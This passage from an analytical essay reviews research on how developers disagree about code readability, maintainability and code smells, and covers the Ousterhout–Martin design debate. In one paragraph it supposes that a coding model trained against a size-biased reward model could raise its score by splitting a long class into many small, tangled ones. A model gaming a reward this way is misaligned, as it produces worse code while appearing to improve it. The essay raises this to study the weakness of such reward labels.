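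The results for individual aspects are more useful for training than the overall figure. The intraclass correlation was 0.81 for whether the code separates functionality logically, 0.80 for nesting and 0.78 for length, but only 0.67 for naming and 0.53 for whether the code uses familiar patterns. Developers agreed less about naming even though it was one of the aspects most closely related to overall readability. If these figures are for the panel's averaged scores, two developers' scores for length correlate at only about 0.26. Length is easy to measure, so the developers presumably disagreed about how long is too long.

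### Engineers who know exactly how two programs differ

*Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) found similar results with a larger group of engineers. The study recruited 73 people with a software engineering background and a computer science degree through the research platform Prolific. To qualify, they had to identify without error which of two programs had more comments, had more separate functions or required more computation. They then compared 2,944 pairs of Python programs. The two programs in each pair solved the same problem and differed mainly in one property, which was labelled for the engineers. Three people rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer the first) to 5 (strongly prefer the second).

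| Difference between the programs | Average gap between two engineers |
|---|---|
| Amount of commenting | 1.93 |
| Division into functions | 1.81 |
| Computational cost | 1.67 |
| Readability, by a formula | 1.49 |

If everyone picked one of the six answers at random, the average gap would be 1.94. This benchmark is rough because the engineers did not use all six answers equally often, but their answers on commenting were about as far apart as random ones. Agreement was hardly better on the choice between versions A and B of the invoice code, shown in the second row.

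Overlooking the difference can't explain why these engineers disagreed. Taste is a natural explanation, but carelessness would produce the same average gap. In a pilot, participants got through about 90 pairs an hour, which left 40 seconds to read each problem and its two programs. Even without repeated pairs, the data could help separate the two explanations. An engineer who likes comments should consistently favour the more heavily commented program, whereas one who clicks carelessly should show no such pattern.

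### Predicting one person's ratings

If a person's taste is stable, a few of their past ratings should help predict the next one. Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Personalized Code Readability Assessment*, using ratings from Buse and Weimer's 120 students and Scalabrino and colleagues' nine students. They grouped the five-point scores into three labels: unreadable (1 or 2), neutral (3) and readable (4 or 5). They then showed GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, three snippets with one student's labels and asked it to predict that student's labels for other snippets.

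They chose the three examples by taking the snippets that the other students disagreed on most, taking the most disputed snippet under each of the three labels, or picking at random. They compared the results with Scalabrino and colleagues' feature-based model, which was trained on the most common label that the other students had given each snippet and had no data on the student whose ratings it had to predict. The table shows F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, averaged over the three labels and over students.

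| | Buse and Weimer's snippets | Scalabrino and colleagues' methods |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-based model | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o with three of the student's labels | 0.34 to 0.35 | 0.38 |

On average, the personalised predictions were slightly worse. The gap was wide only for unreadable code in Buse and Weimer's data, where the feature-based model had an F1 of 0.46 to 0.47 and GPT-4o had 0.20 to 0.23.

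This is weak evidence that students' tastes are unstable. The feature-based model was trained on other students' ratings of similar code, while GPT-4o was given only three labels, too few to distinguish a student who dislikes long lines from one who scores everything harshly. Vitale and colleagues suggest training a language model on everyone's ratings first, then adding the personal examples.

They also calculated how well a model could do if it predicted the same label for every developer. A model that always chose a snippet's most common label would reach an F1 of only 0.39 on Buse and Weimer's snippets and 0.53 on the methods, so it would still get many individual judgments wrong. Some of those errors would occur because some developers rate more harshly than others, rather than because they prefer different code.

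### Ratings that contradict each other

To find out why personalisation had failed, Vitale and colleagues looked for students who contradicted themselves. They drew 384 random pairs of snippets from each dataset, enough to estimate a percentage to within five points. For each pair, they took the ratings that one randomly chosen student had given to both snippets. Two of the researchers independently judged whether the two ratings were consistent. They accepted any rational explanation visible in the code, even one they disagreed with. For instance, if a student had given the snippet with more descriptive names a lower score, the researchers counted the ratings as consistent, because that student might dislike long names. They called a pair contradictory when the student had rated two very similar snippets differently for no visible reason. A third researcher settled disagreements.

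In Buse and Weimer's data, 121 pairs (32%) were judged contradictory, as were 90 (23%) in Scalabrino and colleagues' data. The two judges disagreed on 23 pairs in the first dataset and 59 in the second. If both judges called pairs contradictory about equally often, those counts imply a kappa of about 0.86 for the short snippets in the first dataset and 0.4 to 0.65 for the longer methods in the second, where there is more code in which to find a reason.

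The percentages don't measure noise, because no student rated the same snippet twice. The method can count too many contradictions, because a student may have had a reason that the judges didn't think of, such as knowing one of the libraries. In the example the researchers print, the student called one fragment neutral and a similar one readable, which may be a difference of a single point. The method can also count too few, because two snippets drawn at random nearly always differ in some visible way, and judges could use any such difference to explain any pair of ratings. A student who rated at random would therefore seem consistent much of the time. Repeating the exercise with ratings shuffled between snippets would show how often. The 32% would be much stronger evidence of inconsistency if the judges found contradictions in, say, 40% of the shuffled pairs than if they found them in 90%.

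*Psychometrics in Behavioral Software Engineering* (2020) describes a stricter way to check consistency when people might remember their earlier answers. Researchers build two versions of a test from different but closely matched pieces of code, give both to the same people and correlate the results. Random pairs of snippets aren't matched this way, so the judges had to decide case by case whether two snippets were similar enough to deserve the same score.

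### Grading the same program twice

An experiment at King's College London did repeat an item, though with student graders (Messer, Brown and colleagues, 2024, *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?*). The researchers paid 28 senior undergraduate, master's and doctoral students the usual rate for teaching assistants. Nearly all had programmed for more than five years, but most had never graded before. They worked in seven groups of four, and everyone in a group independently marked the same 40 predator-prey simulations, written in Java by first-year students. They used the course's grading guide and a scale of 14 grades from F to A++.

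| Criterion | Average alpha | Lowest and highest group | Average change on regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.22 | −0.07 to 0.45 | 1.79 grades |
| Code elegance | 0.10 | −0.14 to 0.30 | 1.25 grades |
| Documentation | 0.05 | −0.12 to 0.21 | 1.57 grades |
| Readability | 0.05 | −0.11 to 0.17 | 1.36 grades |

Agreement was low even on correctness, which graders had to judge by how well an open-ended program met its brief, and it was close to zero on the other criteria. This is partly because most of the programs were similarly good, with only about a tenth of the grades below B−. Graders then have few differences to agree on, and alpha falls. Messer and colleagues therefore also calculated Gwet's AC2, which is designed for cases where one answer dominates, and got about 0.6 for every criterion. The graders broadly agreed that most of the programs deserved good grades, but not on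 which ones were better, which is what a reward model has to learn.

The written feedback shows that some of this disagreement was about standards. One program received C, B−, A− and A++ for elegance. The grader who gave it a C objected to repeated code that belonged in a shared parent class, while the one who gave it an A− praised its solid implementation. Other cases look more like noise. One grader gave a D− and an F for correctness to two submissions that both contained only the template supplied by the course.

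The 28 graders worked in two batches with a two-week break between them, and to test their consistency, one program from the first batch was repeated in the second under a new number. Twenty-two graders did not notice, and only one of them gave the program the same four grades again. The averages in the last column of the table cover all 28 graders, including one who recognised the program and changed both sets of grades to F for plagiarism, so they may understate the inconsistency. In interviews, 24 of the 28 said that they had graded consistently.

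Graders with more than a year's experience changed their grades less, but there were only four of them. Having up to a year of experience made no clear difference to how well graders agreed with one another.

### How much of the disagreement is noise

The grading experiment allows a rough estimate of how much of the disagreement between graders comes from noise in each person's grading. When the same person graded a program twice, the two readability grades differed by 1.36 steps on average. If four graders had identical standards and this much noise, their grades would typically span about 2.5 steps (for normally distributed scores, the expected span of four is 1.8 times the expected gap between two). The actual span was usually three steps or more, except among the very lowest grades. Noise would account for about two thirds of the variance between graders if the typical span were three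 steps, and for a little under 40% if it were four. Differences in strictness and taste would account for the rest. The estimate depends on one repeated program per grader, and a grader who had become stricter by the second batch would appear noisy.

These studies give no comparable figure for working developers, because neither the JetBrains developers nor the engineers recruited through Prolific rated the same code twice. Their disagreement can still be divided up under different assumptions. If two developers' ratings correlate at 0.3, about what most of the readability data imply, and severity is left aside, the shares of variance depend on how well developers would agree with themselves.

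| Correlation with one's own earlier ratings | Shared quality | Taste | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 30% | 50% | 20% |

The grading experiment fits the middle row best, with noise and taste each accounting for a large part of the disagreement, but developers judging short functions may be more consistent than novice graders marking whole programs. Which row is correct makes little difference to the reliability of a large panel's average, but it affects how closely that average matches each developer's stable judgments. A model that reproduced the average perfectly would correlate with those judgments at 0.87 in the top row, 0.71 in the middle row and 0.61 in the bottom row. If the top row is correct, personalising the model would therefore add little.

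## Professionals rating the maintainability of whole classes

In *Defining a Software Maintainability Dataset* (2020), Schnappinger, Fietzke and Pretschner showed experts whole Java classes instead of short snippets. A class groups related data and methods, and in Java it usually fills one file. The 70 unpaid volunteers were professional quality analysts, engineers who maintain software and researchers who study software quality. Their employers included Airbus, BMW, Facebook and Oracle, and they had up to 15 years' experience of assessing software.

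The classes came from nine projects that together had 15,714 files and 1.4 million lines of code. Five were open source, such as the testing framework JUnit 4 and the 3D modelling program Art of Illusion, and four were commercial systems for insurance, staff scheduling and printing. A random sample would have contained few extreme classes, which are the ones quality reviewers most want to find. The researchers therefore measured properties such as size and nesting, grouped similar classes, and sampled more heavily from the small groups of unusual ones. The smallest group in Art of Illusion had 10 of its 470 files. A batch of 47 files included four of these, while a random draw would have included about one.

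For each class, the experts said how far they agreed on five points:

- People can read the code easily.
- It is clear what the code means.
- The code is complex.
- Someone should break the code into smaller parts.
- The code is maintainable overall.

The experts chose from four answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with no neutral option. The researchers gave no formal definitions because they wanted the experts' own intuitions. They call the fourth question modularity, but it covers only whether the class or its methods are too big. The experts could see where a class was in the project's folders but not the code that used it.

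### How often the experts disagreed

The final data cover 519 classes, each with at least three valid ratings. For each pair of experts who had rated the same class, Schnappinger and colleagues added up the differences between their answers, which could total at most 15 points.

| Difference between two experts on the same class | Share of 2,872 pairs |
|---|---|
| At least one answer differs | 73.4% |
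| More than 5 points in total | 17.2% |
| More than 10 points in total | 1.2% |

The 73.4% figure makes the disagreement look worse than it is, because it includes cases where one expert chose "strongly agree" and another "weakly agree" on just one question. The 17.2% figure is more informative because it includes only pairs in which the experts' answers differed by more than one step per question on average.

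One expert found a class readable, clear and maintainable, while another gave nearly the opposite answers, a total difference of 13 points. The researchers examined the code and found simple methods next to complex ones, and unhelpful variable names next to good documentation. They thought a reviewer could defend either view on every question. In 24 other pairs, the two experts gave identical answers to the four specific questions but disagreed about overall maintainability, apparently because they weighed the same strengths and weaknesses differently.

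Within one company, only 9.9% of pairs were more than five points apart. Shared conventions may explain this, as the JetBrains researchers suspected they did for their own ten developers. But the other groups that Schnappinger and colleagues examined showed no such difference, and one low figure among several could be due to chance.

### Estimating a right answer from conflicting ratings

To train a model, the researchers needed one label per class. They would have preferred the experts to discuss their disagreements, but the 70 volunteers did not have time. Instead, the researchers used expectation maximisation, which estimates the right labels and the experts' reliability together. Dawid and Skene popularised this use of it in 1979 with the example of several doctors diagnosing the same patient. The researchers chose it over a simple majority vote because a vote would have treated careful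 and careless experts alike, and they did not want to assume that more years of experience meant better judgment.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Make a first guess at the right label for each class, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as correct and work out each expert's error pattern, meaning how often they give each answer to classes with each label.
3. Use the error patterns to recalculate how probable each label is for each class.
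4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probabilities settle.

In step 3, a label's probability is proportional to

(share of classes with that label) × (chance that expert 1 would give the answer they gave, if the label is right) × (the same for expert 2) × …

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cleo judge whether eight classes are easy or hard to maintain.

| Class | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
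| 1 | hard | hard | easy | hard |
| 2 | hard | easy | hard | hard |
| 3 | hard | easy | easy | easy |
| 4 to 8 | easy | easy | easy | easy |

The majority labels make two classes hard and six easy. Ana called both hard classes hard, while Ben and Cleo each missed one of them. Of the six easy classes, Ana wrongly called one hard (class 3), and the other two made no mistakes. Now take class 3 again:

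If it is hard: 2/8 × 1 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/16

If it is easy: 6/8 × 1/6 × 1 × 1 = 1/8

The probability that class 3 is hard is therefore (1/16) / (1/16 + 1/8) = 1/3. In the next round, class 3 counts as one-third hard. This makes Ana look more reliable and the others more likely to miss hard classes, so the probability rises to 53%. It then rises to 67% and 76% in later rounds and approaches 100%, so the method ends up agreeing with Ana even though the other two outvoted her.

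That result is right if Ana is the most perceptive of the three, but the ratings would be the same if she were merely the strictest. Perhaps Ben objects only to long methods, which class 1 has, and Cleo only to cryptic names, which class 2 has, while Ana objects to both and also to the missing comments in class 3. Then none of them has made a mistake. The procedure can't produce that answer, because it assumes that each class has one right label and that any other rating is an error. It also assumes that the experts' errors are independent given the right label, so it would treat ratings from two experts who learned the same habits at the same company as independent evidence.

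Schnappinger and colleagues weighted the experts' ratings instead of taking a plain majority. They discarded ratings made far faster than average and gave a starting weight of zero to implausible combinations, such as code rated maintainable but also unreadable, unclear and highly complex. As part of a game-like design, the platform later showed experts their estimated error rates, which would have been high for an expert with unusual but consistent standards.

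Each expert also provided few ratings for this purpose. An average expert rated about 28 classes, and only 7.7% of all classes received the worst maintainability label. The procedure therefore had only about two examples from which to estimate how a typical expert rates the worst code.

Even so, the resulting labels look very certain. Schnappinger's dissertation, *On Machine Learning Assisted Software Maintainability Assessments* (2023), reports that the winning label for overall maintainability had an average probability of 89%. Its probability fell below 50% for only one class, where the two middle labels got 44% and 34%. Schnappinger cautions that a different expert or a single changed vote would alter these probabilities. They also depend on the assumption that a right label exists, so reviewers can disagree about a class even when its label has a probability of 95%.

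### The average expert

Schnappinger and colleagues did not break down the differences between pairs of experts by question. The closest available figures compare each expert's answers with the final labels. *A Preliminary Study on Using Text- and Image-Based Machine Learning* (Schnappinger, Zachau and colleagues, 2022) gives these figures for readability, understandability and complexity, based on the 374 classes available for that study. The dissertation gives the figure for overall maintainability, based on all 519.

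| Question | Average expert matches the final label | Most common label's share of classes |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | 65.8% | 54.3% |
| Understandability | 63.3% | 51.6% |
| Complexity | 70.3% | 59.4% |
| Overall maintainability | 70.1% | 53.2% |

Neither source gives a figure for the question of whether to split the class. Experts matched the label most often on complexity, but answers to that question were also the most lopsided because most of the classes were simple.

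These percentages overstate how much the experts agree, because each expert's own vote helped determine the label. Three people choosing among the four answers at random would match the most common answer in their group 56% of the time. If they chose at random but picked each answer as often as it occurs among the final maintainability labels, they would match it 65% of the time. The 70% figure and the kappa of 0.53 that goes with it are therefore much weaker evidence of agreement than they appear. With three or four raters per class and labels that mostly follow the largest group, a 70% match implies that two experts gave the same answer on overall maintainability only about 40% to 60% of the time. The final labels are not arbitrary, however, since several teams have predicted them from the code.

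### Predicting the labels from simple measurements

Schnappinger, Fietzke and Pretschner began with more than 170 automatic measurements of each class and kept 132 that did not duplicate one another. In *Human-level Ordinal Maintainability Prediction Based on Static Code Metrics* (2021), they trained models on eight projects and tested them on the ninth, in rotation. Their best model for telling easy classes from hard ones needed only five measurements:

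- the length of the longest method
- the number of lines in the class
- the number of lines inside methods
- the average length of a method
- cognitive complexity, a score for how hard the code's branches and loops are to follow

Four of the five are measures of size. With them, the model reached an F-score of 91.3%, which in this study means the share of classes it classified correctly. The average expert scored 88.1%, and a model that labeled every class easy would have scored 79.4%.

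On the original four labels, the models' best accuracy was 72.9%, against 70.1% for the average expert, although the expert had a slightly higher kappa (0.53 against 0.51). The study concludes that its models perform as well as an average human expert. More exactly, they predict a panel's combined verdict about as well as one member's vote does. Personal taste and noise affected the experts' ratings, as they did those of the students whom Buse and Weimer compared with their model. But the experts' ratings also helped determine the combined verdict, while the model had no part in it. Neither result shows that the model could replace an expert who has to explain what is wrong with a class.

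Duplicated code and coupling (how much a class depends on others) did little to predict the experts' ratings, although earlier studies had linked duplication to maintenance effort. Schnappinger's explanation is that experts who saw one class at a time couldn't notice either.

### How much of the agreement is about length

Sébastien Bertrand and his co-authors wanted to find maintainability problems while allowing for disagreement within a development team. In *Replication and Extension of Schnappinger's Study on Human-level Ordinal Maintainability Prediction* (2023), they repeated the predictions on the 304 open-source classes that Schnappinger and colleagues had published as *A Software Maintainability Dataset*, first with 33 measurements of their own and then with only one, class size.

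They also predicted an average score for each class, from 0 (easy) to 3 (hard), calculated from the probabilities of the four labels. In the table, AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random hard class as harder than a random easy one. Squared error penalises large misses more than small ones, and lower is better.

| Predictor | Easy or hard (AUC) | Four labels (squared error) | Average score (squared error) |
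|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer for every class | 0.50 | 1.49 | 0.91 |
| Average expert | 0.83 | 0.41 | – |
| Fixed size limits | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Model given size only | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Model given all measurements | 0.97 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

For the easy-or-hard task, the fixed limit was 275 lines. This rule, which used only line count, predicted the experts' joint verdict as well as the average expert did. The model given only size had a higher AUC than the rule, partly because it could rank classes by degree, whereas the rule gave only a yes or no. In predicting the average score, the model given only size had about 70% less error than giving every class the same score, and the model given all the measurements had about 80% less.

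Bertrand and colleagues hoped that the average score would capture disagreement. They suggest that a score of 2.5 may mean that half the experts chose each of the two worst labels. But the published probabilities come from expectation maximisation and are not vote shares. By the replication's calculation, predicting the average score from only the winning label for each class would give a squared error of just 0.02, so most of the disagreement had already been lost before anyone tried to predict the score.

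Borg, Ezzouhri and Tornhill (2024), in *Ghost Echoes Revealed*, compared the same 304 labels with scores from commercial tools. One was CodeScene's Code Health, which combines 25 code smells (signs of poor design) into a single score. Tornhill founded CodeScene and Borg leads its research.

| Predictor | Easy or hard, share correct | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| CodeScene's Code Health | 93% | 0.95 |
| Bertrand and colleagues' best model | 92% | 0.97 |
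| Limit of 275 lines | 91% | 0.95 |
| SonarQube, estimated repair time | 86% | 0.86 |
| Microsoft's Maintainability Index | 84% | 0.89 |
| SonarQube, repair time relative to size | 61% | 0.60 |

Borg and colleagues say that every predictor except the last outperforms the average expert, whose F-score they give as 0.88. But 0.88 is the share of correct answers from the 2021 study, while the predictors' scores use a different F-score that counts only the maintainable classes and is higher on these data. They also list the expert's accuracy as 70%, which is the result for four labels. With two labels it is 88%, so the Microsoft index and SonarQube's repair time are slightly less accurate than the average expert, and the line limit is slightly more accurate.

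The two SonarQube rows help test the role of size. SonarQube, a widely used code checker, estimates how long it would take to fix all the rule violations in a file. This total predicts the experts' labels fairly well. Dividing it by the estimated time needed to write the file, which depends on the number of lines, gives worse predictions than labelling every class maintainable. One five-line class got a D on this ratio, on a scale from A to E, for three minor violations, although the experts had judged it maintainable. The experts seem to have responded to how much there was to deal with in a class rather than how many faults it had per line.

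Some of the experts said they could form an accurate impression from the shape of the code before reading it. The 2022 study tested this by training a standard classifier on small pictures of whole files, in which the text of long classes was often too small to read. The classifier matched the final label for complexity 67% of the time, compared with 70% for the average expert. For readability and understandability, it matched only 58% of the time, so those judgments depended more on the text of the code.

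### Length as a stand-in for design

Class length only partly explains the experts' ratings. The percentages Borg and colleagues report imply that the 275-line limit caught about 47 of the 66 classes experts rated hard to maintain, missed about 19 shorter ones, and raised about seven false alarms. Code Health, which looks for design problems, caught only about four more of the hard classes than the line limit did. The replication also found that long classes rarely got good ratings, while ratings of short classes varied more. Experts apparently agree that very long classes are a problem, but they don't rate a class well just because it is short.

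The choice of classes probably makes length look more important than it would be in everyday work. Schnappinger and colleagues deliberately included unusual classes, and people easily agree that a huge class is worse than a tiny one. Also, 43 of the 66 hard classes came from Art of Illusion, so anything that distinguishes that program from the other four will appear to predict maintainability. When Bertrand and colleagues tested on one project at a time, the AUC of the 275-line limit fell from 0.84 to 0.67 on average, while their best model still reached 0.90. These averages suggest that line counts are less useful for comparing classes within a project, but they are unstable because three of the five projects had five or fewer hard classes.

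The questions may also have drawn the raters' attention to size. One asked whether the code should be split, and the answers correlated with overall maintainability at −0.74. Understandability correlated most strongly, at 0.80, followed by complexity at −0.73 and readability at 0.72, both similar to the question about splitting. Because the correlations are so similar, the five answers may largely reflect one general impression of the class.

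Experts rarely needed to mention length in their written comments because a question already covered it. They complained instead about broken coding conventions, hardcoded values, commented-out code, unhelpful comments and leftover "todo" notes. A long class has more room for all of these. It is also more likely to mix several responsibilities, which most developers consider a design fault. Experts would give such a class the same rating whether they disliked its mixed responsibilities or its length, and a model would learn to rely on line count either way.

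To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to have experts rate classes of about the same length. Agreement that stayed high would mean the experts share a sense of design that goes beyond size, whereas a sharp drop would mean most of their agreement came from length. These data can't show which explanation is right. They also don't measure whether experts agree on how classes should fit together, because the experts saw only one class at a time.

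This gap matters if the labels are used to train a reward model, which would learn mainly to prefer short classes with short methods. A coding model could then raise its score by splitting one long class into ten small ones, much as version B of the invoice code splits one function into four. Even if the calls between the ten classes were tangled, each class would look fine by itself, and no expert rating in the data would count against the result.

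## Disagreement over design: code smells and the Ousterhout–Martin debate

When developers argue about how to divide a program into parts, they often speak of code smells, patterns that suggest a poor design. One example is feature envy, in which a method works mainly with another class's data. Suppose an Invoice class has a method that reads a customer's name, street, postcode and city and joins them into an address label. One reviewer would move it into the Customer class, so that a change in how the program stores addresses affects only one place. Another would leave it where it is because only invoices need labels in that format. Both can see that the method fits the description of feature envy and still disagree about whether to change it.

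### Three inspectors per script

Masoumzadeh, Saavedra and colleagues (2024), in *Do Experts Agree About Smelly Infrastructure?*, studied agreement about smells in infrastructure code, the scripts that set up and configure servers. Their data came from the development of GLITCH, a tool that searches these scripts for nine security smells, including a password written into the script, an empty password, a web address without encryption and a download with no check for tampering. These smells leave much less to opinion than feature envy does, so one might expect inspectors to agree about nearly all of them.

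Seven graduate students with about five years' experience labelled 241 scripts for Ansible, Puppet and Chef, three widely used configuration systems. Calling them "experts" is generous. Saavedra, who had helped create the tool, labelled every script, and two others labelled the scripts for each system. They worked independently, line by line, from the fixed list of nine smells. A label normally went into the reference data for testing the tool if at least two of the three gave it to the same line.

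| | Ansible | Puppet | Chef | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three inspectors agreed | 64 | 60 | 79 | 203 |
| Two agreed | 45 | 51 | 67 | 163 |
| Only one gave the label | 4 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Share with at least one dissent | 43.4% | 48.7% | 46.6% | 46.3% |

The 46.3% probably understates the disagreement, because labels that only one inspector gave were mostly left out of the reference data. The study's totals allow a rough correction. Each unanimous entry contains three matching pairs of labels and each two-to-one entry contains one, which makes 3 × 203 + 163 = 772 matching pairs. The inspectors gave 1,215 labels in all, and each label could match one from either of two colleagues:

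chance that a given colleague gave the same label = (2 × 772) / (2 × 1,215) ≈ 0.64

So when one inspector reported something, a given colleague reported the same thing a little less than two thirds of the time.

No single inspector or smell accounts for most of the splits. The most divisive smell was "admin by default", giving a default user an administrator's powers, which accounted for 27 of the 67 two-to-one splits in Chef and 12 of the 51 in Puppet. Its splits in Chef usually arose because Saavedra had not labelled database commands run as the root user, the account with full powers. In Ansible, unencrypted web addresses caused the most splits, 10 of 45.

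Dissent on some smells also came almost entirely from one inspector. Saavedra cast 9 of the 10 dissenting votes on unencrypted addresses in Ansible and all 11 in Chef. In Puppet, one inspector cast all 10 dissenting votes on conditional statements with no default case. Random slips would have been spread more evenly, so these inspectors probably either read the rule differently from their colleagues or never got into the habit of looking for that smell.

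Some disagreements arose because categories of smell overlap. A script that sets the username to "root" gives a default user full powers and also contains a login detail that anyone can read, so it fits both "admin by default" and "hard-coded secret". On one such line, two inspectors chose "admin by default" and the third chose "hard-coded secret". Other disagreements were oversights. In one Puppet script, Saavedra reported an address beginning with "http://" that both colleagues had missed, although the problem is easy to see.

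Masoumzadeh and colleagues recommend that inspectors talk before labelling, to align their reading of the smells, and again afterwards, to catch oversights. They did not test this, but they plan an experiment in which one group labels alone and another shares its knowledge. They also cite earlier work by Oliveira and colleagues in which collaboration made developers more effective at finding smells in ordinary programs. Discussion would probably settle the oversights quickly, since an inspector only has to point at the line. Overlapping labels need a rule, and Masoumzadeh and colleagues propose recording only the more specific smell when two coincide. They estimate that this would also remove 67 of the tool's false alarms. Any rule that everyone followed would raise agreement, even a worse one, so the increase would not show that the inspectors had come to share a view of what is dangerous.

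### Smells in ordinary Java programs

For comparison, the same study used MLCQ, a dataset in which 26 developers labelled Java code for four smells. Two concern classes, the blob (a class that does too many different things) and the data class (one that only holds data), and two concern methods, feature envy and the long method. Developers gave different smells to only 20 (1.6%) of the 1,235 code samples that at least two of them had labelled. Masoumzadeh and colleagues conclude that developers understand Java smells in much the same way but differ in how they understand infrastructure smells.

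The two percentages measure different things, though. In 10 of the 20 Java cases, one developer wrote "blob" and another "data class", and in the other 10 they split between "feature envy" and "long method". The 20 don't include any cases where one developer saw a smell and another saw none, which is the most common kind of dispute about a smell. The infrastructure figure does include such cases. Blob and data class are also close to opposites, so few people would confuse them. The 1.6% is evidence that developers rarely mix up the names of the smells, but it doesn't measure how often they agree that a particular class does too much.

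In the comparison, developers with more expertise were neither more nor less likely to cast a dissenting vote on the Java code.

### Two authors and one program

Labels rarely come with reasons, so it is hard to tell a considered view from a mistake. Two well-known authors on software design have explained their reasons at length. In *Clean Code*, Robert Martin tells programmers to write very small functions and to treat most comments as a sign that the code is not clear enough on its own. John Ousterhout, a computer scientist at Stanford, disagrees on both points, and the web page for his book, *A Philosophy Of Software Design*, lists them as significant differences between the two. Martin and Ousterhout discussed these differences online and in person from September 2024 to February 2025. Ousterhout (2025) announced the written record and invited comments in *APOSD vs. Clean Code*, and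 Martin (2025) reprinted it as an appendix to the second edition of *Clean Code*.

Much of the exchange concerns a short program that finds the first *n* prime numbers. Edsger Dijkstra devised the method, and Martin took it from an essay in which Donald Knuth argued that programmers should write programs as explanations for other people. The program tests the odd numbers in turn. For each prime p, it stores a multiple of p and raises that multiple until it reaches or passes the number being tested. If the two are equal, the number is not prime. The multiple can start at p², because any smaller multiple of p also has a smaller prime factor that rules it out. For example, the program rejects 15 as a multiple of 3, so it does not need to check whether 15 is a multiple of 5.

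The originals are in Java. The two Python sketches below show the difference in style using the same method. The first follows Ousterhout's preferences.

```python
def first_primes(n):
    primes, multiples = [2], [4]
    candidate = 3
    while len(primes) < n:
        is_prime = True
        for i in range(1, len(primes)):
            # A composite number has a prime factor
            # no larger than its square root.
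            if primes[i] ** 2 > candidate:
                break
            # Adding 2p skips the even multiples of p.
            while multiples[i] < candidate:
                multiples[i] += 2 * primes[i]
            if multiples[i] == candidate:
                is_prime = False
                break
        if is_prime:
            primes.append(candidate)
            # Smaller multiples of this prime also have
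            # a smaller prime factor, so start at its square.
            multiples.append(candidate ** 2)
        candidate += 2
    return primes
```

The second follows Martin's.

```python
class PrimeGenerator:
    def first_primes(self, n):
        self.primes, self.multiples = [2], [4]
        candidate = 3
        while len(self.primes) < n:
            if self.is_prime(candidate):
                self.register_prime(candidate)
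            candidate += 2
        return self.primes

    def register_prime(self, prime):
        self.primes.append(prime)
        self.multiples.append(prime ** 2)

    def is_prime(self, candidate):
        for i in range(1, len(self.primes)):
            if self.primes[i] ** 2 > candidate:
                return True
            if self.next_odd_multiple(i, candidate) == candidate:
                return False
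        return True

    def next_odd_multiple(self, i, candidate):
        while self.multiples[i] < candidate:
            self.multiples[i] += 2 * self.primes[i]
        return self.multiples[i]
```

The argument for the second version is that a reader who only wants to know what the program does can stop at the main loop, which checks whether a number is prime and, if so, registers it. Martin's own code in the book splits methods further. Even the step that stores 2 as the first prime has its own method, set2AsFirstPrime, according to the listing on Idiomdrottning, a programmer's website. Martin's test for splitting a method is whether the extracted part does less than the original and can take a descriptive name.

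Ousterhout answers that programmers can find a name for anything, so the test excludes very little. He judges a method mainly by how much detail it hides from its callers. A good method does a lot of work behind a simple interface, which is what a caller needs to know to use it. Splitting the method adds interfaces, and if the pieces depend on one another, a reader still has to learn all of them.

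The second sketch has this problem. Its is_prime method gives right answers only if callers pass it odd numbers in increasing order, because the running multiples never go back down. After the program has generated the first ten primes, is_prime(9) returns True, since the running multiple of 3 is past 9. The method's name doesn't mention the required order. In the first sketch, the same logic is inside the loop, where no other code can call it out of order. A defender of small methods could reply that the method is only for internal use, or that a better name would include the condition.

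Dan Cross, a programmer who replied to Ousterhout's announcement, made a similar complaint about Martin's final version. That version keeps the number under test in a variable that several methods share, so a reader can't understand the main loop without reading the other methods. Cross has a very low opinion of Martin's advice, yet he liked the main loop and tried to keep its structure in his own version. He gave up on separating the prime test from the loop because keeping the two synchronized took more effort than it was worth.

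### What the authors could measure

Measurement settled a few of their disagreements about the program. Martin's first rewrite during the exchange raised every prime's multiple in one loop and checked them in another, whereas the earlier code did both in a single loop and stopped at the first match. Ousterhout timed the rewrite and found it three to four times slower. Martin later claimed his final version was faster, but Cross timed it against Ousterhout's and found almost no difference: 1.03 against 1.02 milliseconds for 10,000 primes, and 422 against 419 for a million.

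Cross also found that Martin's final version crashes when someone asks for only the first prime. A programmer could make this ordinary mistake in either style. The slowdown is more relevant to the argument about small methods, since it arose when Martin moved two jobs from a shared loop into separate methods. But a programmer who noticed the slowdown could have avoided it and still used small methods.

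### Comments

Ousterhout asked whether the program needed comments to explain its two least obvious steps, one of which was starting each prime's multiples at the prime's square. Martin agreed that the algorithm was subtle. When he rewrote it 18 years earlier, he thought the names would make his intentions clear, but when he returned to it, he needed an hour-long bike ride to work out why the multiples started at the square.

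This is good evidence that names alone were not enough for this program, especially because it comes from the person who chose them. It is weaker evidence about code in general, because few everyday functions depend on a fact from number theory, which is hard to express in a name. The invoice code in versions A and B doesn't depend on any such fact.

Their other example, which is closer to everyday work, drew different proposals from four experienced programmers. It is one line of code for a method called addSongToLibrary, which takes a title, a list of authors and a duration in seconds. Martin could not imagine a comment that would improve it. Ousterhout wanted comments to say what format an author's name should have and whether the library was in memory or on disk. In replies to Ousterhout's announcement, Cross proposed giving authors their own data type, so that a caller could not supply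 the wrong format, and another programmer thought the storage location should stay hidden, since a well-designed library can change where it stores songs without its callers noticing.

The contents pages of the new edition of Martin's *Clean Code* list explanations of intent and warnings of consequences among good comments. The same chapter has a section on "lying comments", which describe what the code used to do. The choice between commenting more and commenting less depends partly on whether a developer expects missing or false explanations to be more common.

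### Writing the tests first

The third subject is test-driven development (TDD), a term Kent Beck coined. A programmer using it writes a small test that fails, then just enough code to pass it, and repeats the cycle every few minutes.

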